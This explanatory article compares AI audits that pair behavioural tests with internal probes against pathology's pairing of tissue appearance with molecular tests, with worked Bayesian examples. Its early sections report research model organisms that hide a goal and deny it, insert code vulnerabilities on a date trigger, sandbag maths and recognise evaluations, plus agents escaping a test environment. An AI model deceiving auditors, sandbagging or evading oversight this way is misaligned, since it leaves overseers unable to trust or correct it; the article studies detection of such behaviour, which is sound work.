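# Combining behavioural evaluations with internal probes in AI audits, and what pathology's practice of pairing tissue appearance with molecular tests can teach

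## What are behavioural evaluations, internal probes and molecular pathology?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, often by people outside the company that built it, to find out whether the system has an important property, such as a tendency to discriminate or to deceive its users. Auditors of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use two kinds of evidence. In behavioural evaluation, they give the model questions and tasks and judge its replies. In internal measurement, they read the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, similarly use both a tumour's appearance under the microscope and molecular tests of its DNA and proteins.

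The two kinds of evidence about a model can conflict. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to promote Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out GPUs (the chips that run AI), but only when a line in its standing instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. With that line present, the model recommended Bird Labs in reply to 158 of 159 questions about GPUs. When an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden goal, it denied having one all 92 times, so an auditor who relied on such questions would have passed it. The researchers also ran a classifier on the model's internal numbers. In a set of 255 such denials, the classifier flagged 240 as lies, at a setting that wrongly flagged at most 2% of honest answers.

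When a model shows nothing wrong in an interview but a classifier flags deception, the auditor has to decide what to conclude. In this case the researchers knew the model had a hidden goal because they had put it there themselves. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology for what is here a model built with a known hidden behaviour so that people can check audit methods against it. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know in advance whether it has a hidden behaviour.

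When the line in the instructions marked the user as a free customer, the model never recommended Bird Labs in 159 tries, so the same denial was true. The classifier flagged only about 2% of those denials. An auditor therefore could not tell from the wording of a denial whether it was a lie. But one GPU question from an enterprise account would very probably have exposed the goal, so the case shows a failure of the interview rather than of behavioural testing in general. The model also wrote out its reasoning before replying, and under the enterprise setting that reasoning stated the goal almost every time. The researchers removed the reasoning before running the classifier so that the lying and honest transcripts had the same structure.

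Pathologists face the same kind of conflict. A tumour in the midline of a child's brain can look slow-growing under the microscope but carry an H3 K27 alteration, which affects the proteins that DNA winds around and predicts a poor outcome. An infiltrating tumour of this kind receives grade 4, the most severe, whatever it looks like (Viaene, 2023, *Pediatric brain tumors*). AI auditing mostly lacks written rules like this one for handling conflicting evidence.

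That contrast raises three questions. Does pairing behavioural and internal evidence make an audit more accurate than using either alone? What does it mean when the two disagree? Which parts of pathology's practice apply to models whose internals people understand poorly?

### How a language model turns text into a reply

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (the Bird Labs model has 64). In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the result at each position separately. Both modules add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from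 the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer ℓ like this, leaving out some rescaling:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention adds its output but before the MLP does. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Each layer adds to a running sum, so what an early layer adds can persist into later ones, where the model can use it and an auditor can look for it.

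After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. An auditor who sees only the reply "No" cannot tell whether the model assigned it a probability of 99% or 55%.

### Tools for testing a model

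A behavioural evaluation assesses a model only by its outputs in response to chosen inputs. Exam-style benchmarks are behavioural evaluations, and so is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. These tests are fast and cheap, and they can cover a wide range of situations. They also directly test what people usually care about, which is how the model behaves.

The main weakness of behavioural evaluations is that they test a finite set of inputs, while the auditor also wants to know how the model behaves on others. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers through different computations, one of which may fail in new conditions. A model may have seen the test questions during training. It may also recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the survey's example of a hidden condition,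 a model organism wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Testers who never varied the date would have found nothing, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

An internal measurement is any measurement of a model's activations. The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Researchers fit the weights on examples already labelled, for instance as true or false. The Bird Labs case used a more complex classifier, a small neural network that took in activations from six layers and many positions at once, but averaged sets of linear probes separated that model's lies from its honest answers about equally well.

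A probe can only detect what the activations contain. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model that conceals its hostility with one trained to rationalise hostile answers as justified. The probes distinguished the concealing model from an ordinary baseline but failed to distinguish the rationalising model from that baseline. The paper attributes this failure to the rationalising model's text, which produces no trace of the internal conflict that the probes depend on. If that is right, a deception probe is a poor general test for danger, since a model can be dangerous without lying.

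A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns to convert an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, from which a matrix D can approximately rebuild h, so that h ≈ Dz. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero. People, or another language model, then infer what a feature stands for from the passages that activate it most strongly. An auditor can therefore find something that nobody thought to build a probe for. However, the inferred meanings can be wrong, and in a badly tuned autoencoder between 10% and 50% of the features may almost never activate.

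Steering alters a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. A researcher might average the activations over requests the model refuses, subtract the average over requests it accepts, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. If refusals then become more common, the direction of that difference has some causal influence on refusing, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish. This still falls short of an explanation, because the added vector may disturb several features at once, and a direction found on one task may have no effect on another.

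An auditor's access to the model determines which of these tools they can use. Black-box access lets them send inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access lets them reach the internals as well. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to retrain the model, and call partial access to the internals "grey-box". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same three levels. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, instead treat access as a scale that starts with the reply text, then adds the word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a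 time from the output end.

The intermediate steps on that scale can be quite useful. In the Bird Labs case, the researchers also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of replies admitting and denying a lie. This method needs no access to hidden layers, and it caught 226 of the 255 lies at the same 2% setting, compared with the classifier's 240.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations, and some investigators get less. For example, three researchers carried out the only external investigation after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers had six days and could not query the main model involved.

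### What tissue tests measure

A pathologist starts with a tissue section, a slice thin enough for light to pass through. Two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, colour the cell nuclei blue and most of the rest pink. The pathologist examines the tissue's morphology, which includes the shapes and arrangement of the cells, how many are dividing and whether parts of the tissue have died. These features help show whether the sample contains a tumour, what family the tumour belongs to and, for many types, its grade, which predicts how aggressive it will be. Brain tumours run from grade 1 to grade 4, and the criteria differ by type. For example, the grade 3 threshold is five dividing cells in ten high-power microscope fields for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma and twenty for meningioma.

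Diagnosing a tumour by its appearance can go wrong in two main ways. First, different tumours can look alike. Viaene describes low-grade tumours of glial cells, or of mixed glial and nerve cells, as notorious for this. In one of her cases, the tissue section fitted several diagnoses, so the pathologist could report only a low-grade tumour of that broad group until a molecular test identified the type by finding a duplication within the gene *FGFR1*. Second, the sample can mislead, because a needle that takes tissue from the edge of an aggressive tumour may collect cells that look harmless.

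Molecular tests measure the tumour's chemistry, and each has its own blind spots:

- **Antibody staining** (immunohistochemistry) uses antibodies that bind to one chosen protein, so that colour marks the cells that contain it. It usually takes less than a day. A stain for the commonest H3 K27 mutation misses tumours that reach the same state by another route. A different stain, for a chemical mark that these tumours lose, catches them, but one group of ependymomas (a different brain tumour) loses the mark too.
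- **DNA sequencing** can read hundreds of genes at once and find mutations, as well as fusions between genes. It needs tissue of good quality and can take two to four weeks. A mutation may also fail to identify the tumour, because several types share it; *BRAF* V600E is one such mutation.
- **Methylation profiling** records the pattern of small chemical tags, methyl groups, along the DNA, and a computer classifier compares the pattern with those of known tumour classes. It can separate tumours that have no defining mutation. Sometimes it finds no match, and different versions of the classifier can give different matches for the same tumour.

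Methylation profiling is perhaps the molecular test most like an AI probe, since both apply a trained classifier to a long list of measurements that no human could read directly. Viaene advises always interpreting its result alongside the morphology and the other molecular findings.

### How to count a test's errors

Measuring a test's accuracy requires a reference standard, the best available answer to compare the test's results with. For the Bird Labs classifier, the reference combined the researchers' knowledge of the goal they had trained into the model with the labels a second language model assigned to each reply. The honest answers were denials of goals that the model did not have.

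| Classifier's result | Lies | Honest denials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 240 | at most 8 |
| Not flagged | 15 | at least 426 |
| Total | 255 | 434 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, here 240 of 255, or 94%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here at least 426 of 434, or 98%. A flagged honest denial is a false positive, and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. Lowering the cut-off catches more lies but also flags more honest answers.

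The columns of such a table are only as accurate as the reference standard. *Did you lie?* (2026), by Cooney, Africa and Irving, discusses the concern that a model organism may not hold the belief it is supposedly lying about. One of their organisms answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues' classifier flagged 13 of its 282 denials. The classifier may have failed, or the model may not have represented its denials as false, in which case "lie" is the wrong label.

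AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a test's performance over every possible cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The Bird Labs classifier had an AUROC of 0.997.

A high AUROC does not guarantee high sensitivity at the cut-off an auditor would use. On two other organisms in *Telling FIBS*, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, but with the cut-off set for 2% false positives it caught 42% of one organism's lies and 17% of the other's. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsified reports reached an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

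## How do pathologists combine tissue appearance with molecular tests, and what do they do when the two disagree?

In May 2014, 27 neuropathologists met in Haarlem, in the Netherlands, to work out how to use molecular results in diagnosing brain tumours. The World Health Organization (WHO), which publishes the standard classification, still defined these tumours mostly by their appearance under the microscope. The agenda included what to call a tumour with the molecular features of one type and the appearance of another. The group's recommendations, published in *International Society of Neuropathology‐Haarlem Consensus Guidelines for Nervous System Tumor Classification* (Louis, Perry and colleagues, 2014), centre on a report in four layers.

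The first layer is the integrated diagnosis. The second is the histological classification (the diagnosis from the microscope), the third is the grade, and the fourth lists the molecular results. The pathologist completes the first layer last, since it depends on the others, and marks it "pending" while the laboratory runs the molecular tests. In Viaene's example of a finished report, on a tumour from the right frontal lobe, the histological classification is only "high-grade glioma", which covers many tumours. The molecular layer lists mutations in three genes, and one of these mutations defines a specific disease, so the integrated diagnosis is "diffuse hemispheric glioma, H3 G34-mutant, CNS WHO grade 4" (CNS stands for central nervous system).

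Some diagnoses require a molecular result. One is atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour, an aggressive brain tumour that mostly affects children. Under Louis and colleagues' scheme, a pathologist may diagnose it only after showing that the tumour has lost the INI1 or BRG1 protein, or has a mutation in the gene for either one.

| Layer | Loss or mutation found | No loss or mutation found, or no test done |
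| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated diagnosis | Atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour, grade 4 | Embryonal tumour with rhabdoid features, grade 4 |
| Histological classification | Embryonal tumour with rhabdoid features | Embryonal tumour with rhabdoid features |
| Grade | 4 | 4 |
| Molecular information | INI1 or BRG1 lost or mutated | Both proteins present, or status unknown |

The tissue appearance and grade are the same in both columns, but without the protein or gene result, the pathologist can only describe what is visible under the microscope. The right-hand column covers both tests that found nothing and tests that nobody ran. A reader can tell these apart only from the molecular layer, where the guidelines require the pathologist to state when a recommended test is pending or missing, and to give the reason if nobody performed it.

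The group kept morphology as the only basis for diagnosing some tumour types, and for others it allowed a provisional label where a hospital cannot run the molecular test. It also borrowed from pathologists who diagnose blood cancers the principle of defining each disease as narrowly as possible and accepting that some tumours will not fit any category. Broader categories would include those tumours, but a diagnosis would then predict the patient's outcome less reliably.

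### How the WHO adopted the scheme

The WHO adopted integrated diagnosis in 2016 and extended it in 2021. Wood, Halfpenny and Moore (2019), in *Applications of molecular neuro-oncology*, describe how this changed the classification of infiltrating gliomas, tumours whose cells spread one by one through the brain. Pathologists had long used the category "oligoastrocytoma" for tumours that seemed to mix two cell types, but they often disagreed about which tumours belonged in it. Molecular tests sorted nearly all of these tumours into either astrocytoma or oligodendroglioma, so the WHO dropped the category. To be diagnosed as an oligodendroglioma, a tumour must now have both a mutation in the gene *IDH1* or *IDH2* and the loss of two chromosome arms, 1p and 19q, even if it looks like a typical oligodendroglioma under the microscope.

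The clearest case of a molecular finding overriding tissue appearance is the H3 K27 alteration in midline tumours. The WHO calls tumours with this alteration diffuse midline gliomas and automatically assigns them grade 4, even when they look low-grade, because the alteration predicts survival better than appearance does. A pathologist still has to establish the tumour's infiltrating growth and its location before the alteration counts. The report also records the low-grade appearance in its second layer, so a later reader can see that the two findings conflicted.

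*Diagnostic accuracy of neuropathological assessment across different diagnostic settings for high-grade gliomas* (Christoforou, Elmuradova and colleagues, 2026) describes a 55-year-old woman with a tumour in the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain. A neuropathologist without access to molecular tests diagnosed a diffuse astrocytoma of at least grade 2. A second hospital profiled the DNA methylation of another sample and classified the tumour as an H3 K27-altered diffuse midline glioma, grade 4.

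A similar rule covers astrocytomas without an *IDH* mutation. According to *Molecular Testing in Gliomas*, one that looks like grade 2 or 3 should count as a glioblastoma, the most common grade 4 glioma, if it has extra copies of the gene *EGFR*, a gain of chromosome 7 together with a loss of chromosome 10, or a mutation in the region that switches on the gene *TERT*. Tumours with these features had turned out to behave about as aggressively as glioblastomas. This followed the order Louis and colleagues had asked for, in which a test becomes part of the definition only after several independent studies provide conclusive evidence.

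### Does adding molecular tests improve the diagnosis?

Much of the evidence comes from studies that add methylation profiling to a diagnosis made with the microscope. *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (Moosa, Alanany and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 75 children's brain tumours tested this way at a hospital in Qatar, using one classifier from Heidelberg and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifiers confirmed the microscopic diagnosis in 66 tumours (88%), and in 41 of those (54.7% of the 75) they also made it more specific. They contradicted it in the remaining nine (12%).

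Four of the nine contradictions had low classifier scores. In two of these, the classifiers labelled the sample as normal tissue, probably because the sampled block held too few tumour cells. The others had high scores; the paper gives their number as five in its results and four in its discussion. The hospital's team re-examined the slides, used further molecular tests and kept the microscopic diagnosis every time. This is only moderate evidence that the classifiers were wrong, because the reviewers knew both results and were judging their own hospital's diagnosis.

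Ten other samples in the study contained abnormal brain tissue but no tumour, and they provide a better argument for still examining tissue under a microscope. The NIH classifier labelled three of them low-grade glioma with high confidence. One was a malformed cluster of blood vessels, and the other two were malformed brain tissue, from tuberous sclerosis and focal cortical dysplasia. A second look at the slides confirmed that the children had no glioma. A doctor who relied on the classifier alone might have operated on or treated a child for a cancer the child did not have.

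In *Multiomic neuropathology improves diagnostic accuracy in pediatric neuro-oncology*, Sturm, Capper and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study of 1,204 young patients from 65 centres in Germany, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand. The reference pathologists worked without seeing the molecular results. Microscopic diagnosis and methylation class agreed for 67.8% of tumours, and methylation made the diagnosis more specific for 49.7%. About a fifth of the tumours had no confident match to a methylation class. In 5% of cases, the two methods differed in a way that would have changed the recommended treatment. That 5% includes 15 samples in which the pathologist had found no tumour or reached no firm conclusion, so not all of these cases are contradictions.

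A weekly board of specialists discussed the conflicting cases, usually with brain scans and gene sequencing results available, but could not resolve 71.4% of them. Among the cases where it reached a consensus, it adopted the methylation class in 42.9% and the microscopic diagnosis in 9.5%. In most of the others, it decided that the two were compatible. Sturm and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the usual lack of a diagnostic gold standard, especially when a tumour has no mutation that identifies it.

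They could also check the diagnoses against survival. The conflicts that mattered were most common in tumours that looked like high-grade gliomas, and most of those had the methylation profile of a lower-grade tumour. These patients lived significantly longer than patients whose tumours both looked high-grade and had a high-risk profile. Methylation group also separated long from short survival better than grade (3 or 4) did. Heavier treatment probably doesn't explain the longer survival, because only five patients in the low-risk group had received both radiotherapy and chemotherapy. This evidence suggests that judging by tissue appearance overstated the danger for some children. But the median follow-up was 22 months, which is short for tumours that may grow slowly.

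In Sweden, *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* covered 240 children's tumours. The two methods conflicted in 6% of cases. The judge was different from the one in the Qatar study: an experienced neuropathologist re-examined the conflicting cases blind. This re-examination supported the methylation result, the opposite of the finding in Qatar. Blinding may explain the difference, but each study had only a handful of conflicts, so the tumours themselves may have differed.

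Christoforou and colleagues used methylation profiling as the reference standard, so they counted it as correct whenever it disagreed with a pathologist's diagnosis. Against that standard, a general pathology department in Berlin found 79% of high-grade gliomas among 130 patients and missed 20, while a specialist department found them all. Sampling may explain part of the gap, because the specialists examined the same piece of tissue that was profiled, while the general department had examined a different piece. The researchers caution that disagreement with the reference does not prove the first diagnosis wrong.

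The share of diagnoses that a molecular test changes also depends heavily on which tumours are studied. *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification* cites recent studies in which methylation profiling changed between 9.8% and 25.0% of diagnoses. *The central nervous system tumor methylation classifier changes neuro-oncology practice* reports 84%, but two senior neuropathologists already doubted the diagnoses of all 55 tumours in that study. A third of the changes added a molecular detail or subtype without replacing the microscopic diagnosis.

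A wrong diagnosis can have serious consequences. *Prognostic significance of molecular subgroups in survival outcome for children with medulloblastoma* covers 48 Malaysian patients diagnosed with and treated for medulloblastoma. Methylation profiling later pointed to a different tumour in seven of them, six of whom had died. The study can't show that the right treatment would have saved them, because several of the other diagnoses, including glioblastoma, are often fatal anyway.

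### What pathologists do about a disagreement

The rules differ by tumour type, but they tend to follow the same order. Pathologists first check the specimen and the assay, then repeat the doubtful reading, and then run a test that works in a different way. If the results still conflict, they either apply a rule about which result prevails or report the case as unresolved.

Pathologists check the specimen first because the two tests may not have measured the same cells. Louis and colleagues warn against surgeons sending fragments straight to a molecular laboratory, since nobody knows whether a fragment contains tumour until someone examines it under a microscope. Laboratories also make mistakes. Sturm and colleagues' board traced one conflict to a swapped sample. Moosa and colleagues included the same medulloblastoma in batch after batch, and an unusually low score for it in one batch exposed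 a technical fault.

Tests for mismatch repair are an example of this checking. Cells use four proteins, working in pairs, to correct copying errors in their DNA. When a tumour loses one of the proteins, errors build up in short repetitive stretches of DNA called microsatellites. A pathologist can stain the tissue to see whether the proteins are present. The pathologist can also look for the effect of losing one, a change in the length of the microsatellites, using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA. The result matters because tumours with this defect often respond to immunotherapy, and because the defect can be inherited.

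When staining shows that a mismatch repair protein is missing but PCR finds stable microsatellites, Rüschoff, Schildhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for deficient mismatch repair and microsatellite instability*, advise first checking how much of the PCR sample was tumour, because DNA from normal cells can mask instability. In one of their cases, a bowel cancer with its tumour cells scattered in small clusters, PCR found the instability only when it was run on tumour cells cut out of the section. Staining can also mislead, because it fades in both tumour and normal cells if the tissue was poorly preserved. Pathologists should therefore judge only those areas where the normal cells have stained properly.

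How often the two tests conflict varies widely. In a French series of 3,800 tumours that Rüschoff and colleagues review, PCR found no clear instability in 1.2% of the bowel cancers that had lost a protein. The figure was 8.6% for cancers of the womb lining and 21% for a mixed group of other cancers, though that group had only 19 tumours. Nádorvári, Kenessey and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of standard mismatch repair deficiency and microsatellite instability tests*, found far more disagreement in Budapest, where the two tests conflicted in 136 of 703 tumours (19.3%), nearly always because a protein was missing but PCR did not find high instability. Leaving out samples with less than 20% tumour cells barely changed the rate.

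Part of the disagreement in the Hungarian study came from the stain. When a tumour had lost a protein only in patches, PCR found high instability in 3 of 49 cases, compared with 61 of 103 when both proteins in a pair were missing. PCR did not find high instability in the other 42 tumours with this classic paired loss, and Nádorvári and colleagues could only suggest that unidentified problems in handling the samples caused this. The conflict rate in the French bowel cancers would have been a very poor predictor of the Hungarian rate.

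Repeating a reading helps most when the result lies near a cut-off. Breast cancer pathologists face such results when testing for HER2, a growth-signalling protein that several drugs target. They stain the tumour for the protein and score it 0 or 1+ (negative), 2+ (equivocal) or 3+ (positive). A score of 2+ leads to a gene test, in which someone counts the copies of the *HER2* gene in each cell and compares that number with the count for a marker on the same chromosome. This result can also be borderline. When it was in *Rate of reclassification of HER2-equivocal breast cancer cases to HER2-negative*, a second pathologist recounted at least 20 cells, including some from the area with 2+ staining. If the count was still borderline, the tumour was classified as negative.

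Testing more tissue from the same tumour seems to add little. *HER2 double-equivocal breast cancer in Chinese patients* covers 1,777 tumours with 2+ staining. Gene testing classified 244 of them (13.7%) as positive and the rest, including borderline cases, as negative. Testing a second block of tissue found only 19 more positives, about 1.3% of the negatives, and took considerable staff time.

When two tests disagree, a third test that works differently can explain why, even if repeating the first two would not. Rüschoff and colleagues describe a 31-year-old man with a bowel tumour in which all four mismatch-repair proteins stained strongly. Because he was young for the disease, the laboratory ran PCR anyway and found high instability. Gene sequencing then revealed a mutation that cuts off the MSH6 protein near its end, at position 1,321 of 1,360. The antibodies attach to an earlier part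 of the protein, so repeated staining would have kept detecting it even though it no longer worked. The stain had correctly shown that the protein was present, but it was a mistake to assume from this that the protein worked.

Knowing what a test can miss also helps a pathologist decide when further testing is unnecessary. The usual stain for *IDH*-mutant gliomas detects only the most common mutation. After a negative stain, a pathologist can sequence the two *IDH* genes to look for rarer mutations. Wood and colleagues consider this generally unnecessary in older patients with a typical glioblastoma and no earlier tumour, because the rarer mutations hardly ever occur after the age of 54. The older test for the chromosome losses that define oligodendroglioma can give a false positive. It uses fluorescent probes that attach near the ends of the chromosome arms, so it can register a loss when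 only a small piece is missing, as happens in some glioblastomas. The WHO therefore recommends methods that measure the whole arm.

An unusual combination of results can itself be informative. In the French series, 42.7% of tumours with an odd staining pattern or a conflict between stain and PCR came from patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk, compared with 21.4% of tumours with the classic findings. A conflict also doesn't necessarily rule out immunotherapy. *Response to PD-1 inhibition in MMRd/MSS pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a pancreatic cancer that responded to immunotherapy although it had lost mismatch-repair proteins and had stable microsatellites. However, this was only one patient, and Rüschoff and colleagues found no definitive evidence that immunotherapy works when a single protein is missing and the microsatellites are stable.

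### Rules for which result prevails, and labels for when none does

If checking and further tests don't resolve the conflict, a written rule may. The rule for H3 K27 settles the grade this way. For HER2, the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the College of American Pathologists issued a rule in 2018 that combines the gene count with the stain, as *The concordance between IHC and ISH for HER-2 testing in breast cancer* describes.

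| *HER2* copies per copy of the chromosome marker | *HER2* copies per cell | When the tumour counts as positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or more | 4 or more | Always |
| 2 or more | Fewer than 4 | If staining is 3+ |
| Fewer than 2 | 6 or more | If staining is 2+ or 3+ |
| Fewer than 2 | At least 4 but fewer than 6 | If staining is 3+ |
| Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 4 | Never |

The gene count decides the clear cases in the top and bottom rows, and the stain decides the ones in between. Earlier versions of the guideline had an "equivocal" category for the gene test, and *Consensus Guidelines on Human Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor 2 (HER2)-Low Testing* points out that this caused problems for doctors deciding on treatment. The 2018 rule gives them a yes or a no, but it does so partly by convention, and a tumour just under the line is still borderline.

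Brain tumour pathologists can leave a case open by using one of two WHO labels. "Not otherwise specified" (NOS) means that the molecular information is missing or incomplete, perhaps because the sample was too small or the test failed, so the tumour still needs a test. "Not elsewhere classified" (NEC) means that the tests worked but the results fit no recognised diagnosis, so the tumour needs research. The Haarlem example put both situations in the same column. Wood and colleagues expect NEC to become rarer as molecular studies describe more tumour types.

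Pathologists can also leave the grade open. Louis and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous glioma with dying tissue and new blood vessels, which would be grade 3 as an oligodendroglioma and grade 4 as an astrocytoma. The pathologist can report it as "at least" grade 3. For methylation profiling, *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* summarises more recent advice to record the classifier's version and score, and how closely the tumour matched a known class, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the result.

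Experts sometimes still disagree after seeing the results of an extra test. Köbel, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Mesonephric‐type adenocarcinomas of the ovary*, studied a rare ovarian cancer that pathologists often mistake for endometrioid carcinoma, a more common type. The mistake matters because, after adjustment for age, stage and one protein marker, patients with the mesonephric type had about three times the risk of dying of their disease. Five specialists examined slides from 66 cases and chose between the two diagnoses. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.376. They could then request the results of four antibody stains and revise their diagnoses. Kappa rose to 0.727, and the number of unanimous diagnoses rose from 43 to 53.

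That left 13 cases in dispute. In nine of them, one of the specialists had seen no reason to ask for the stains and so never saw the results. In seven, including some of those nine, the specialists had trouble reconciling the stains with what they saw on the slide. Four of these tumours had stained for the markers of neither cancer, and two had stained for both. Eleven of the 13 had already undergone methylation profiling, and all eleven had a mesonephric profile. In four of those, most of the specialists had chosen endometrioid carcinoma. If the methylation profile is right, as Köbel and colleagues believe, a majority vote would have given the wrong diagnosis in those four cases.

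### Settling a disagreement by outcomes

The MINDACT trial in early breast cancer followed patients to see what happened to them, whereas a panel of experts can only reinterpret the evidence it has. The trial enrolled 6,693 patients in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011 and rated each patient's risk twice. The clinical rating came from a formula that uses features such as tumour size, grade and spread to lymph nodes. The genomic rating came from MammaPrint, which measures the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. As *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions* describes, patients with two low ratings had no chemotherapy and patients with two high ratings had it. The trial randomised only the patients whose ratings disagreed.

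The trial's main analysis covered patients with high clinical risk and low genomic risk who went without chemotherapy. The investigators had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for five-year survival without distant spread had to be above 92%. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* gives the result as 94.7%, with an interval from 92.5% to 96.2%, so the trial met its target. *Beyond Chemotherapies* cites the resulting estimate that about 46% of women at high clinical risk might not need chemotherapy.

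MINDACT tested whether doctors could safely act on one of the two ratings. It did not establish which rating had described the tumour correctly, so it needed no reference standard for a tumour's "true" risk. Such a trial requires thousands of patients, years of follow-up and a treatment that doctors can ethically assign at random.

However, patients in the same group who had chemotherapy did about 1.5 percentage points better at five years, though the difference was not statistically significant. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* notes that the trial was too small to settle this comparison, and weighs the possible gain against the harms of chemotherapy, which include severe heart failure and acute leukaemia, each in about 0.5% of patients. *Recommendations from the European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer for multigene testing* gives a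 hazard ratio for distant spread or death of 0.65, with an interval from 0.38 to 1.10, so chemotherapy might have cut the risk by more than half or raised it slightly. For patients with the opposite conflict, a low clinical and a high genomic rating, the interval ran from 0.40 to 2.01, which is too wide to guide treatment.

At eight years, chemotherapy had significantly improved survival without distant spread among patients in the main group aged 50 or under, by 5.0 percentage points, but had not benefited older patients. For a younger woman with conflicting ratings, a low genomic rating is therefore a much weaker reason to skip chemotherapy than the five-year result had suggested.

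## When does a second test make a verdict more accurate?

Few auditors can follow a model for years to see how it turns out, as the MINDACT investigators followed their patients. An auditor with two test results has to calculate the probability of a fault from those results, the tests' error rates and how common faults are.

The calculation uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A 5% chance is therefore odds of 1 to 19. It also uses a likelihood ratio for each result, which is how many times more often the result occurs in faulty models than in sound ones. For a positive result, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For a negative result, it is one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. The rule is then:

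posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of result 1 × likelihood ratio of result 2

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the tests' errors are conditionally independent. A faulty model that passes the first test must be no more likely than any other faulty model to pass the second, and the same must hold for false alarms on sound models.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden fault. A behavioural test has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and a probe has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.05 = 14 on the behavioural test and 0.80/0.10 = 8 on the probe. A negative result has a ratio of about 0.32 on the behavioural test and 0.22 on the probe.

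If a model fails the behavioural test and the auditor has not yet run the probe, the odds of a fault are 14 to 19, a chance of 42.4%. Most models that fail are sound because sound models are much more common overall. If the probe is also positive, the odds rise to 112 to 19, a chance of 85.5%. The table shows the results for 20,000 models when the auditor runs both tests on all of them.

| Behavioural test | Probe | Faulty models | Sound models | Chance of a fault |
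| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 560 | 95 | 85.5% |
| Positive | Negative | 140 | 855 | 14.1% |
| Negative | Positive | 240 | 1,805 | 11.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 60 | 16,245 | 0.37% |

The two middle rows show the cases where the tests disagree. In both, a fault is more than twice as likely as it was before any testing, so the two results do not cancel out.

### When the tests make the same mistakes

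Now suppose that every sound model that fails the behavioural test also tests positive on the probe. Each test alone is as accurate as before, but 950 sound models now have two positive results, instead of 95. The chance of a fault after two positives falls to 37.1%, which is lower than the 42.4% after a positive behavioural test alone. Among models that fail the behavioural test, the probe now flags all of the sound ones but only 80% of the faulty ones, so a positive probe is weak evidence that the model is sound. A negative probe would prove a fault, because no sound model fails the behavioural test and passes the probe.

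This is an extreme case, but the accuracy figures for the separate tests can't rule it out. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) describes how to put limits on a combined result when the dependence between tests is unknown. In the invented example, limits of this kind put the chance of a fault after two positives anywhere from 34.5% to 100%.

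Statisticians correct for dependence by adding a covariance term. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, calculates the rate at which both tests wrongly flag a healthy animal as the product of their separate false-positive rates plus the covariance. In the example above, the product is 0.005 and the covariance is 0.045. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect on sensitivity. When tests are positively dependent, the second test is less sensitive in people whom the first has called negative.

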